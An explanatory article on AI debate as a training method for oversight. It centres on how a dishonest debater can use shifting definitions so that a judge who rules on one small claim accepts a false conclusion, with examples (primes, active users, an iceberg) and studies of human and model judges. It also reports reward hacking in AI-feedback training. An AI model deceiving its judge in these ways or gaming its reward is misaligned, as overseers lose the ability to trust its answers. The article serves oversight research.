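# How shifting definitions can make a false claim look valid in AI debate

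## What are AI debate and equivocation?

AI debate is a training method in which two AI systems argue over the answer to a question and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which one wins. Researchers developed it for questions that the judge could not settle alone. A speaker equivocates by using a term in two senses in an argument that holds only if the sense stays the same. Equivocation is relevant to AI debate because many debates end with the judge ruling on one small piece of a long argument, and a term can change its sense between that piece and the rest.

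### Rewarding answers that the judge cannot check

Developers train many AI systems by reward. A person or another model rates the system's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. This works as long as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones. In *Writeup*, an account of work at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist. If a layperson pays the physicist according to how good the answers look, the physicist has a reason to give lazy and incorrect ones. Training by reward can likewise favor such answers from a model that knows more physics than its raters.

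Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured the effect at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings. The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a smaller model as judge, and used the correct answers only to monitor training. As training went on, the model's reward rose while its share of correct answers fell. It was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge would accept, a failure known as reward hacking.

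### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a remedy in *AI safety via debate*. They observe that some tasks are harder to supervise than others. A person can demonstrate an easy task for the system to imitate. For a harder one, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, the person cannot demonstrate the task but can still recognise success. For still harder tasks, an answer may have flaws too subtle for the person to notice, so another system has to point them out. That criticism may itself be mistaken, in which case someone has to point out the mistake, and so on. Irving and colleagues see debate as the natural limit of this series, with two systems criticising each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to judge.

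In AI debate, two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. At the end, a judge picks the one that said the most useful true thing, and one side's win is the other's loss. "AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each step the judge learns something they would not have thought of alone, and the debate stops when one side no longer expects to change the judge's mind.

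Irving and colleagues propose debate as a way of training AI systems, rather than a way for a person to get an answer by putting a question to two machines, reading the transcript and believing the winner. Once trained, the system can give its opening answer without a debate. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, also described debate as a training method in an interview with Filan (2021). She noted that the winner of a single debate may have won only because the opponent failed to raise the right criticism. She hoped that a model trained over many debates, against an opponent that improves along with it, would learn to give correct answers because those are the ones it can defend.

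All this rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat it as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting. Their game does not require either system to lie, and both may defend the same answer. However, experimenters often assign the sides in advance to see whether the honest debater wins. The honest debater then defends the better answer truthfully, and the dishonest debater defends a worse one by any means the rules allow.

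There is some evidence that the training works, at least in mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without the critic, and then held up while the baseline declined. The gain at the peak is small, and the researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer because in early trials the critic won almost every debate simply by writing at length. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

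### One path through the argument tree

The full case for an answer can be far too long for the judge to read. It is structured like a tree, with the disputed claim at the top, the sub-claims that support it below, and further sub-claims below each of those. A debate can stay short because it follows only one path down the tree.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about prime numbers, in which the dishonest debater asserts that there are nine primes up to 20. There are eight. With the undisputed branches filled in, the tree looks like this:

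- Top claim: there are 9 primes up to 20. (False.)
  - Sub-claim: there are 4 primes from 11 to 20. (True.)
  - Sub-claim: there are 5 primes up to 10. (False, and the debate continues here.)
    - Sub-claim: there are 3 primes up to 5. (True.)
    - Leaf claim: there are 2 primes between 5 and 10. (False.)

The honest debater objects to the sub-claim about the numbers up to 10, so the next round is only about that sub-claim. Making a disputed sub-claim the subject of a new round is called recursion. After another recursion, the debate reaches a leaf claim, the last and smallest on the path, which the judge rules on directly. The only prime between 5 and 10 is 7, so the dishonest debater loses. The ruling on the leaf claim decides the whole debate, even though the judge never counted the primes from 11 to 20.

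If all the sub-claims under a claim are true and together imply it, the claim is true. So a false claim must rest on a false sub-claim or on a bad inference from true ones. The honest debater points to whichever it is. If it is a false sub-claim, the same reasoning applies one level down, and so on until the falsehood is small enough for the judge to see. A debater defending a true claim with a sound tree of sub-claims has no such flaw to hide. Barnes described this to Filan as one debater holding the tree in its head while the other walks down it looking for a flawed leaf. If a capable opponent chose the path and the leaf is still sound, the judge has a reason to trust the parts of the tree that nobody checked.

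Debate can greatly reduce the judge's work. In a version that Irving and colleagues describe, the debaters halve the range of numbers at every round, so a dispute about the primes below a million comes down to a single number in about twenty rounds. The judge adds and subtracts along the way and tests only that number at the end. Irving and colleagues also formalize the idea using complexity theory. People may find the method's way of judging unnatural, because exposing one flaw is enough to win, however many other points the opponent has made, whereas a team in competitive debating loses credit for every argument it leaves unanswered. Without this rule, a single line of argument could not represent the whole tree of possible arguments.

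Some disputes don't divide as neatly as a range of numbers. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from programming, where one AI system has written a large change to a piece of software and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system defends the function by tracing it step by step, and the reviewer picks out one step, a call to a library of ready-made code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the software uses a different version from the one documented. A person can check the version number quickly without understanding the rest of the code.

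Debate works only if the honest debater can find the flaw in an argument. This fails with "obfuscated arguments", which Barnes and Christiano treat as a separate problem in *Debate update*. The judge must also rule on the same claim that was used higher up in the tree, and equivocation violates this second condition.

### Equivocation, and why ambiguity is not the same thing

Logicians have studied equivocation since Aristotle, whose *Sophistical Refutations* deals with bad arguments that pass for good ones, many of them in disputes where one person questions another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a standard example: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so death and happiness are the same thing.

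An argument of this form, a syllogism, needs exactly three terms. Two of them appear in the conclusion, here "death" and "happiness". The third, the middle term, appears in both premises and joins them. Here it is "the end of life", which means the moment when life stops in one premise and the purpose of life in the other. A reader can accept each premise in its own sense, but the argument really has four terms, so nothing joins the premises and the conclusion does not follow. Logicians also call this the fallacy of four terms. *Four Term Fallacy*, a page from an introductory logic course at Lander University, adds that such an argument is not, strictly speaking, a syllogism. The page gives a more everyday example, in which a poor lesson is better than nothing and nothing is better than a good lesson, so a poor lesson is better than a good one.

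Aristotle argued that people fall for equivocation because there are more things than names, so some names have to refer to several things. The shared word then hides the difference in meaning, especially when the difference is slight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) treats ambiguity as a property of signs that have more than one legitimate interpretation, and notes that it is often clear what the speaker of an ambiguous sentence meant. Ambiguity is therefore not a fault in itself. Each precise meaning that a term or claim can have is called a reading. Ambiguity differs from vagueness. "Bald" is vague because it has borderline cases, but it does not have two separate readings as "bat" does.

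Equivocation is something a speaker does with an ambiguous term. *On Equivocation* (Stoneham, 2003) uses two arguments about bats to show how this differs from merely using an ambiguous word. A biology teacher might argue that bats are mammals and bats fly, so some mammals fly. The teacher uses the ambiguous word "bat" twice but does not equivocate, because both premises are true of the same bats. Someone who argues that bats are mammals and bats have handles, so some mammals have handles, has equivocated, because no single meaning of "bat" makes both premises believable.

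Most people would notice if an argument confused a flying bat with a bat that has a handle. Stoneham gives a harder case, adapted from the philosopher Nigel Warburton: equality between all people is impossible because individuals differ, socialism presupposes equality between all people, so socialism is mistaken. "Equality" could mean that everyone ends up the same or that everyone deserves the same treatment. Nobody can tell from the words alone whether the argument equivocates, so one has to ask for the speaker's reasons for each premise and check whether both sets concern the same kind of equality.

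Stoneham concludes from such cases that equivocation is not a logical fault. On his account, the speaker intends one reading throughout, so the argument is valid, but there is no good reason to believe one of the premises on that reading. Textbooks place the fault in the inference, because a term used in two senses counts as two terms and gives the syllogism four terms instead of three. For debate, which account is right matters less than the fact that both are available. If the term keeps one meaning throughout, some premise lacks support, and if its meaning changes to suit each premise, the inference fails.

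A judge cannot deal with equivocation by ruling against whoever speaks ambiguously. Barnes and colleagues limited each argument in their debates to 250 characters, which was so short that honest debaters were ambiguous too.

### When a sub-claim has no fixed meaning

The hope behind the argument tree depends on the dishonest debater having to stick to one story. Irving and colleagues measured how much this constraint helps the honest debater in a small experiment that used images instead of words. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that saw only six pixels in total. When the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. When the dishonest program didn't have to name a digit, and won if the judge guessed any wrong one, the honest program's share dropped to 74.4%. With four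 pixels, it dropped from 85.2% to 59.7%.

In a debate conducted in language, a debater can state a claim at the start and never change its wording, yet still leave its meaning open. In the prime number example, "between 5 and 10" does not settle whether 5 itself counts. If 5 does not count, the leaf claim that there are two primes in the range is false, because 7 is the only one. If 5 counts, the leaf claim is true, because 5 and 7 are both prime, but the tree has then counted 5 twice and the two sub-claims no longer add up to five primes. The top claim is false on either reading, and the honest debater can point to a flaw in the leaf claim on the first reading or in the inference on the second. But a dishonest debater who can wait to see which one is attacked before saying what "between" meant can always place the flaw in the part that the judge will not examine.

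## How can a shifting definition make a false claim look valid?

A debater who waits to see which part of an argument the opponent attacks needs a term with at least two readings, each useful for defending a different part. Barnes and colleagues describe the trick with a short schema. The dishonest debater wants the judge to accept a false claim, Y, and argues:

- Part 1: X is true.
- Part 2: X implies Y.
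- Therefore, Y.

The argument's form is valid because if X is true and X implies Y, then Y is true. But X is ambiguous between a weaker reading, X1, which is true but does not imply Y, and a stronger reading, X2, which implies Y but is false.

| Reading of X | Part 1: is X true? | Part 2: does X imply Y? |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | Yes | No |
| X2 | No | Yes |

If the opponent challenges part 1, the debater claims to have meant X1, which is true. If the opponent challenges part 2, the debater claims to have meant X2, which implies Y. The debater can defend either part alone because each column of the table contains a "yes", but no reading supports the whole argument because neither row has a "yes" in both columns.

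No single reading of X can make X true and also make it imply Y, because Y would then be true, and Y is false. This holds however many readings X has. An honest debater who knows that Y is false therefore knows that under every reading, either X is false or X doesn't imply Y, but which problem occurs varies between readings.

Someone has not necessarily equivocated just because no single reading supports both parts of their argument. Stoneham makes this point with the biology teacher's argument about bats. Suppose the teacher had argued that bats are mammals and bats swim, so some mammals swim. If bats do not swim, no reading of "bat" makes both premises true, but the teacher has only made a mistake about animals. In a table like the one above, the column for the false premise would have no "yes", since neither the animal nor the sports equipment swims. An opponent who challenges that premise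 wins. Equivocation is harder to deal with because every column has a "yes", so the person arguing has a good answer to every challenge.

### Why the order of choices matters

The dishonest debater is safe only when choosing a reading after the opponent has chosen which part to challenge. If the debater has to name a reading first, the opponent can challenge part 2 under X1 or part 1 under X2, and the debater loses either way.

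The difference comes down to the order of two phrases, "for every challenge" and "there is a reading". Write D(r, c) for "reading r answers challenge c". Then:

- A debater who chooses the reading last needs only this to be true: for every challenge there is a reading that answers it, or ∀c ∃r D(r, c). In the table above, it is true.
- A debater who chooses the reading first needs more: there is a reading that answers every challenge, or ∃r ∀c D(r, c). In the table above, it is false.

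The two statements are easy to confuse. In a house where each door has its own lock, every door has a key, but no single key opens them all.

Logicians have long explained "every" and "some" in terms of who chooses an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* traces the idea to a lecture that C. S. Peirce gave in 1898. In the modern version, one player defends a sentence and the other attacks it. The attacker chooses the object for "every", and the defender chooses it for "some". Jaakko Hintikka extended this to sentences joined by "and". "A and B" means that every one of the two is true, so the attacker chooses which one to test. When a debater argues for Y by asserting that X is true and that X implies Y, the opponent likewise chooses which of the two claims to challenge.

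In Hintikka's games for ordinary logic, the defender can guarantee a win exactly when the sentence is true. A debater who chooses the reading last can also guarantee a win, but this win shows only that each part of the argument is true on some reading. The judge takes it to show that both parts are true on the same reading.

In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), the philosopher David Lewis examined what follows from premises that are each true on some reading. His example is an argument of the form "A or B; not A; therefore B". Someone might accept "A or B" because it is true on one reading of A, accept "not A" because it is true on another, and conclude B, which may be false. The schema with X and Y expresses the same inference if "X implies Y" means that either X is false or Y is true. Lewis notes that classical logic still preserves truth if each ambiguous term keeps one reading throughout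 the premises and the conclusion. This does not help someone who cannot tell whether the premises were true on the same reading.

Lewis also considers weaker logics that tolerate ambiguity by rejecting this inference. A judge who used one would be safe from the trick, but could no longer infer "Y" from "X" and "X implies Y", a step that an argument tree needs at every level.

To be sure of winning, the honest debater has to learn which reading the dishonest debater has committed to before choosing where to attack. The Stanford Encyclopedia article describes a game in which one player picks 0 or 1 and the other tries to pick the same number without seeing the choice. Neither player has a strategy that always wins, but the guesser would win every time if they could see the first player's number. A debate has the same structure if the dishonest debater writes down a reading in secret and the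 honest debater has to choose a challenge without seeing it. With two readings and two possible challenges, an honest debater who picks at random finds the weak part only half the time.

### A constructed example: active users

The following example is invented. Two debaters disagree about how much money an online service takes in each month. The facts are these:

- 10 million people have logged in at least once this year.
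- 2 million of them use the service every week, and these people spend an average of $5 a month.
- The other 8 million spend nothing.

The service therefore takes in $10 million a month. The dishonest debater argues that it takes in $50 million, because there are 10 million active users and an active user spends $5 a month.

| Definition of "active user" | Number of users | Average spending per month | Monthly total |
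|---|---|---|---|
| Has logged in this year | 10 million | $1 | $10 million |
| Uses the service every week | 2 million | $5 | $10 million |
| Logged in this year for the count, weekly for the spending | 10 million | $5 | $50 million |

Either definition gives the right total if the debater sticks to it. The false total takes the number of users from one definition and the spending from the other. It is five times too high because the yearly group is five times as large as the weekly group.

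In this example, the schema's X is "there are 10 million active users" and its Y is "the service takes in $50 million a month". If active users are people who have logged in this year, X is true, but it does not imply Y, because those people spend only $1 each on average. If active users are people who use the service every week, 10 million of them would bring in $50 million, but there are only 2 million.

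Better evidence about either number would not help the honest debater. If challenged, the dishonest debater can support the count with login records and the spending figure with the weekly users' payment records. The records are genuine, and a careful auditor would confirm both figures.

### The iceberg debate

Barnes and colleagues encountered the ambiguity problem in debates about physics at OpenAI. They took their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful reasoning but little mathematics. The debaters understood the puzzles well, while the judges found them confusing. In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside it floats in a tub of water. Barnes told Filan that this was how the problem first came up.

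One debater argued that the tub would overflow once the air escaped, because the iceberg would then float lower and displace more water. In the schema, X is "the displacement of the iceberg increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

An object's displacement is the volume of water it pushes aside, and a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water. The air in the bubble weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces practically the same amount of water after losing it, and the tub does not overflow. Suppose the ice weighs 9 kilograms and so displaces 9 litres of water. At first, 7 litres of ice and 2 litres of air lie below the waterline. When the air bubbles out and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 9 litres of ice lie below the waterline. The volume of submerged ice has risen by 2 litres, but the iceberg still displaces 9 litres of water because the extra ice has replaced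 the air.

| Reading of "the iceberg" | Does its displacement increase? | Would an increase make the water spill over? |
|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | Yes, from 7 to 9 litres | No, because the ice takes the place of the air |
| The whole object, including the air | No, it stays at 9 litres | Yes |

The debater could use "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent challenged the claim that the displacement increases, and the whole object when the opponent challenged the claim that the water spills over. Both meanings are natural, and a physicist might use either without intending to mislead.

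The phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg" could also mean the volume of ice below the waterline, which is 7 litres at the start, or the water displaced by the weight of the ice, which is 9 litres. "Weight" might mean mass multiplied by gravity, or the force that the iceberg exerts downwards, which is slightly smaller because air buoys the iceberg up. The debaters might also be talking about the displacement of air, either as well as water or instead of it. Barnes and colleagues point out that any of these differences could decide whether a statement about the displacement is correct. They consider displacement a fairly easy concept for a judge, and expect the problem to get much worse with less familiar ones.

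If X had only two readings, the honest debater could ask which one the opponent meant. Barnes and colleagues think the main difficulty begins when nobody can fully specify X in the amount of text the judge has time to read. Whatever the opponent answers, at least two readings remain, and the opponent can still choose between them after seeing the challenge. The number of readings doubles with each independent two-way ambiguity, so a sentence with three has eight readings and a sentence with ten has 1,024.

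Debaters do not have to remove every ambiguity, however. Lewis observes that they only need to remove enough that each sentence is true on all its remaining readings or false on all of them. The two meanings of "weight" are harmless in any step that is true on both or false on both. Lewis had no firm view on whether people can always remove that much ambiguity, especially in perplexing subjects where it is common.

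### Undefined, doubly defined and drifting terms

In the iceberg debate, the debater didn't originally say whether "the iceberg" included the air, so neither explanation contradicted anything the debater had said before. The order of choices matters most in this case, because the debater keeps the choice of definition open until challenged. The prime number debate worked the same way as long as nobody said whether "between 5 and 10" included 5.

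A debater can also define a term precisely in two branches of the tree, but differently in each. In the active-users example, the branch about the number of users might define an active user as anyone who has logged in this year, and the branch about spending might define one as someone who uses the service every week. The debater may have planned this from the start and may never change either definition. Both leaf claims are then unambiguous and true, and the flaw is in multiplying their figures together.

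A company could publish a yearly count of active users in one report and a weekly count in another without misleading anyone, because neither definition is wrong. The error comes from combining the two counts as if they described the same people.

To expose a shifting definition, the honest debater has to attack the step that combines the claims, and the rules of the debate may not allow this. Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem, "misleading implications", in which every claim in the argument is correct but together they suggest something false. If the honest debater has to pick one claim for the next round, none of the available claims is false.

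The meaning of a term can also drift over several rounds. A debater might start with people who use the service every week, then refer to "regular users", then to "people with accounts in use", and finally to all 10 million. Each change is small enough to pass for a rewording, and only comparing the first round with the last shows how far the meaning has moved.

A reader's comment on the writeup by Barnes and colleagues compares this sort of evasion to a guessing game. One player thinks of a word, and the other asks questions to narrow it down. The first player can cheat by switching to a new word whenever the guesses get close, as long as the new word fits all the answers already given. The other player will never catch a contradiction because the answers are all consistent, and the only fault is that the first player did not have a fixed word in mind.

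Drift can also produce a contradiction, as Shackel (2005) argues in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* that it does in Jean-François Lyotard's *The Postmodern Condition*. Lyotard first uses "modern" for any science that justifies itself by appeal to a grand narrative, such as the creation of wealth or the emancipation of the worker. Shackel doesn't object to this definition as long as Lyotard keeps to it. But by the end of the book, in Shackel's reading, Lyotard has attributed to all modern philosophy since Descartes faults that belonged only to the narrower group. Shackel's paper openly attacks postmodernism, and a defender of Lyotard might read the book differently, but the example illustrates drift either way.

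### Comparison with the motte and bailey

Barnes and her colleagues compare the X1/X2 trick to the "motte-and-bailey fallacy", a name that comes from Shackel's paper. A motte-and-bailey castle had a stone tower on a mound (the motte) surrounded by land (the bailey), which was enclosed by a ditch or other barrier. The land was pleasant to live on but hard to defend. When attackers got across the ditch, the inhabitants retreated to the dark, damp tower and moved back out once the attackers gave up.

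Shackel uses the castle to describe how people defend certain doctrines. The bailey stands for the bold claims they want to make but cannot defend well. The motte stands for the dull claims they retreat to under criticism, before returning to the bold ones once the critic has gone.

The simplest case is what Shackel calls a "Troll's Truism", a slightly ambiguous statement that makes an exciting falsehood seem true because it can also be read as a trivial truth. In a later post on the blog Practical Ethics, he gives the example "morality is socially constructed". This sounds like the radical claim that nothing is right or wrong independently of society. The speaker may then explain that "morality" means only people's beliefs about right and wrong, which society obviously shapes. The claim about beliefs corresponds to X1, and the claim about morality itself to X2.

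People can create such an ambiguity by giving an ordinary word a new definition. Shackel calls this "Humpty Dumptying", after the Lewis Carroll character who insists that a word means whatever he chooses. His main example is Michel Foucault, who defines "truth" as a system of procedures for producing and circulating statements. Shackel numbers fourteen references to truth in one passage by Foucault. By his count, eight fit only the new definition, three fit only the ordinary meaning and three fit both. Several readers challenged his treatment of Foucault, and he defended it on the blog. Labelling each use of a word with its meaning, as Shackel does, would immediately expose the shift in the active-users argument, but it requires having the whole argument available.

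The comparison with debate is not exact, and Shackel objects to calling the motte and bailey a fallacy or a form of equivocation. He writes on Practical Ethics that a fallacy is a bad argument, whereas a doctrine is a body of claims. Someone can also retreat from a bold claim to a modest one without changing the meaning of any word, and the people who promote the bold claims may not be the ones who defend the modest ones. The dishonest debater, by contrast, is a single speaker making a single argument that depends on a word changing its meaning. A Troll's Truism is therefore a closer match than the motte and bailey in general.

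Another difference is that people in Shackel's picture abandon the stronger reading, the bailey, when a critic attacks it seriously, whereas debaters can use it as a defence. If an opponent disputes that X implies Y, a debater can openly adopt the stronger reading, X2, and argue correctly that it implies Y, with nobody asking whether X2 is true.

Someone who has retreated to the motte must return to the bailey to get any use from it, and an attentive listener may notice. The dishonest debater can win without returning. If the debate ends with a leaf claim that is true on the weaker reading, the judge accepts it, and under the rules the debater wins the argument for Y, even though that argument needed the stronger reading. Shackel describes the crudest form of the fallacy as "Motte, therefore Bailey". The debater never has to state the "therefore", because the rules already treat a win on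 the leaf claim as a win on the whole argument.

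## Why can a judge who rules on one small claim miss the shift?

Recursion follows a single path through the argument, so the dishonest debater usually has to state only one of the two definitions. The other is the one they would have given if the honest debater had challenged a different sub-claim. In the active-users example, the false total of $50 million a month rests on two sub-claims, and the debate could go either way:

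| Sub-claim challenged | Definition the dishonest debater then gives | Leaf claim | Correct ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are 10 million active users | Anyone who has logged in this year | 10 million people have logged in this year | True |
| An active user spends $5 a month | Anyone who uses the service every week | People who use the service every week spend $5 a month on average | True |

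Only one row of the table happens in any debate. In either row, the judge examines the evidence, correctly rules that the leaf claim is true, and so gives the debate to the wrong side. The judge can't see that the two definitions conflict, because only one of them was written down.

Reading the transcript more carefully would not help the judge. Suppose that at another service, average spending across all 10 million people who logged in this year is $5 a month. The total there really is $50 million, and an honest debater could argue for it in the same words. If the opponent challenged the number of users, the honest debater would give the same definition and the same kind of login records. The judge would see identical transcripts for the two services, although the total is true for one and false for the other. The services differ in how much the occasional users spend, which neither debate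 examined.

Researchers still design debates that end with a ruling on one small claim. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a debater called Alice breaks a problem into smaller and smaller sub-problems. At the lowest level, she wins if her answer to the current sub-problem matches human judgment, and otherwise her opponent Bob wins.

### 243 leaf claims and one ruling

Suppose three sub-claims support each claim and the debate lasts five rounds. The full tree then has 3 sub-claims at the first level, 9 at the second, and 3⁵ = 243 leaf claims at the fifth, and the judge rules on one of those 243.

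If every term has a fixed meaning, one ruling can be enough, because the honest debater can lead the debate to a false leaf claim. But when a definition shifts, all 243 leaf claims may be true, each under the meaning it uses. The error is then a mismatch between two of them, and 243 leaf claims form 243 × 242 / 2 = 29,403 pairs. At one minute per item, a judge could check all the leaf claims in about four hours, but all the pairs would take 490 hours, or about twelve working weeks.

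Some shortcuts would reduce the number of comparisons. The judge could skip the many leaf claims that won't use the disputed term. If the judge had one agreed definition, they could compare each leaf claim with it, which takes at most 243 comparisons. An honest debater who knew where the meaning changed could point to a single pair of claims. But these shortcuts need a written definition or two written claims to compare, and the debaters have written out only the three leaf claims in the final round.

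Repeating the debate doesn't solve the problem by itself. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives the probability of catching a wrong answer in one run as ρ<sup>−d</sup>, where d is the depth of the tree and ρ measures how easily errors in the sub-answers change the overall answer. If ρ is 3 and the tree is five levels deep, the probability is 1 in 243, so the protocol relies on many runs. This works if each sub-problem has one correct answer. But a debater who can redefine a term in each run can end every run on a true leaf claim, and the judge will find nothing wrong unless someone compares the definitions from different runs.

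### Limits on the judge's attention

The debates at OpenAI left little room to explain a shift in meaning. Barnes and colleagues limited each argument, made up of a claim and its two to four supporting sub-claims, to 250 characters. A debater had another 250 characters for all their objections to the opponent's argument. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They also chose questions involving concepts unfamiliar to the judge, since debate is meant to work on such questions.

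Recursion separates each small claim from the argument around it, and Barnes and colleagues point out that this is likely to make the claim's meaning less clear. A judge who sees only "there are 10 million active users" has no reason to ask whether these are the people who spend $5 a month.

To expose the shift, the honest debater has to make an objection that spans two branches. In the sample objection that Barnes and colleagues give for the iceberg debate, the honest debater points out that the opponent's main argument needed the total displaced water to increase, but the opponent is now defending only an increase in the displacement due to the ice. The objection takes up about 220 of the 250 characters allowed. The judge has to remember what the main argument needed, notice that the claim under discussion provides less, and count this against the opponent even though the claim is true.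 Under the rules, the judge is also supposed to concentrate on the final round. Barnes and colleagues found such explanations hard for a judge to follow.

### Why the judge cannot simply penalise ambiguity

Debaters have so few characters that a rule making them lose for being ambiguous would punish both sides. Even people with plenty of time overlook ambiguities. Barnes and colleagues chose several questions that seemed to have one right answer, but while preparing the dishonest arguments, they found that the wording allowed a reasonable case for a different answer.

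The judge also can't penalise every change in a term's meaning. In a comment on the writeup, a reader mentions a sound argument in which x stands for 2 in one place and 4 in another because the speaker squared it in between. The context makes each use clear, and the conclusion doesn't depend on confusing the two values.

Such a penalty would also help the dishonest debater, who can avoid a question by accusing the opponent of being unclear. In an early debate without structured rounds, the honest debater asked what would happen if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant and added a question of their own. According to Barnes and colleagues, the debater was pretending not to understand to gain time.

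An ambiguity matters only if the conclusion depends on it. To tell whether it does, the judge would have to work out a term's possible meanings and check which parts of the argument hold under each, which requires expertise the judge lacks.

### When do simple remedies work?

One remedy is to show the judge the earlier rounds. Barnes and colleagues put all the rounds into one document so that the judge could see what the final claims meant. This can work if the debater has stated both definitions along the path that the debate followed, as when a term drifts over several rounds, but the judge still cannot see a definition that belongs to another branch. In the tree with 243 leaf claims, a judge who reads every round sees only 16 of the 364 claims, the top claim and 15 sub-claims.

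The honest debater can also ask what a term means. Asking is enough if the term has only a few possible meanings, the opponent gives a clear answer, and the question comes before the honest debater chooses which sub-claim to challenge. If the debate has already turned to the number of users, the dishonest debater can safely answer that active users are people who have logged in this year. Questions and answers in the main debate also use up the judge's time.

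OpenAI's debate rules let debaters object to an argument's structure as well as to its individual claims. An objection at the top level, where the sub-claims are combined, works well if both definitions are on record, because the judge can then compare them.

If neither definition is on record, the dishonest debater can deny having mixed them and say that "active" means weekly use throughout, which makes the step to $50 million valid. The honest debater can reply that there are only 2 million weekly users. This reply is true and decisive, but it is a new factual claim about the other branch. At the second service described above, a dishonest opponent could falsely make a similar accusation, so the judge would need another ruling to tell the two cases apart.

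The honest debater may not get to pursue the objection. When several objections were in dispute, Barnes and colleagues let the dishonest debater choose which one the next round would cover, because they wanted a method that worked under unfavourable conditions. They say explaining the shift might sometimes succeed, but "in practice it doesn't seem to work reliably."

Requiring definitions at the start would make the dishonest debater commit to a meaning before seeing the challenge. This works when the definitions soon reach terms that everyone understands the same way. In the prime number example, "greater than 5 and no greater than 10" makes it clear that 5 doesn't count.

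Most definitions introduce new terms that may need defining. If an active user is someone who "uses the service every week", the debaters still have to settle whether opening an email from the company counts as use, and whether someone who joined last month can qualify. If each definition contains three unclear terms, the first requires three more definitions and those require another nine. The debaters soon run out of space, and they cannot know in advance which remaining ambiguities will matter.

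Even when a definition is clear, the word's usual associations may still influence the judge. In *Conceptual control*, Fischer (2020) asks how far people can reason with a familiar word in a newly defined sense. Hearing a word automatically brings to mind what usually goes with it. For example, "she saw it" suggests that the thing was in front of her. Fischer concludes from earlier experiments that people cannot always set such associations aside when a new definition rules them out. A judge could therefore read and accept the definition of "active user" but still picture someone who uses the service all the time.

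### How well do people notice a change of meaning?

There is little direct evidence on how well people detect equivocation in a debate. The closest experiments test whether readers keep to the right sense of a word or notice when one sentence contradicts another.

Fischer, Engelhardt and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Polysemes*, studied the verbs "look", "appear" and "seem". These usually suggest a belief. If a car looks dirty to Jack, he probably believes it is dirty. They can also describe appearance alone. A ship far out at sea looks small, but nobody concludes that it is. Participants read short stories like these and rated their plausibility. Some stories ended with the viewer believing the object was as it looked, and others with the viewer believing the opposite.

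After the opening sentence about the distance, the belief that the ship was small should have seemed less plausible. Yet 111 of 175 participants in the first experiment rated stories with such beliefs as more plausible than those with the opposite belief, as did 22 of 48 in the third. In the second, only 4 of 45 showed the correct pattern. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people did better in the first and third experiments because those also included hard-to-judge stories, which made readers think more carefully. This explanation needs further testing because they divided participants into correct and biased groups after seeing the results.

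A later experiment with 99 participants supports part of it. *The role of context on the suppression of belief inferences* (2026) reports that people who scored higher on tests of reflection and self-control were better at ignoring the inappropriate sense. The correlations were modest, at 0.27 for stories that contradicted the usual inference and −0.22 for those that matched it.

These experiments show how a judge might equivocate without a debater's help, by reading a word in its usual sense even when another sense fits the context. They cover only three verbs and don't measure whether people notice when someone else equivocates.

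In *Validation of illustrated texts*, Frick and Schüler (2026) tested whether people notice plain contradictions. In the first experiment, 180 participants read 20 short texts and judged whether each sentence was consistent with everything before it. In one text, the main character saw some men playing a card game, but after an unrelated passage, a sentence said they were playing chess. Across three experiments, readers missed 40% or more of the contradictions. In the earlier study that Frick and Schüler were repeating, readers had missed nearly half.

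This matters for whether showing judges the earlier rounds would help. The readers had been told to look for inconsistencies, both statements were in the text, and their wording differed. A debater who equivocates keeps the same word and changes only its meaning, which is probably harder to spot. However, the readers had no opposing debater to point out the conflict, and a judge would have one.

### How well do language models notice it?

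Language models may also act as judges, and researchers have tested them on equivocation more directly. In *Truth or Sophistry?*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured whether fallacious arguments could make models abandon correct answers. They used only questions that a model had answered correctly and on which it kept its answer when given a false statement without a supporting argument. They then gave the model up to three arguments for the wrong answer, all using the same type of fallacy.

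| Model | Resisted equivocation | Average over ten fallacies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 29.4% | 77.2% |
| GPT-4 | 79.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.8% | 89.5% |

Equivocation was by far the most effective fallacy against the Llama model, but only slightly more effective than average against the other two. The arguments also contained invented facts, so those facts, rather than the change of meaning, may have caused a model to change its answer. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be much harder to mislead.

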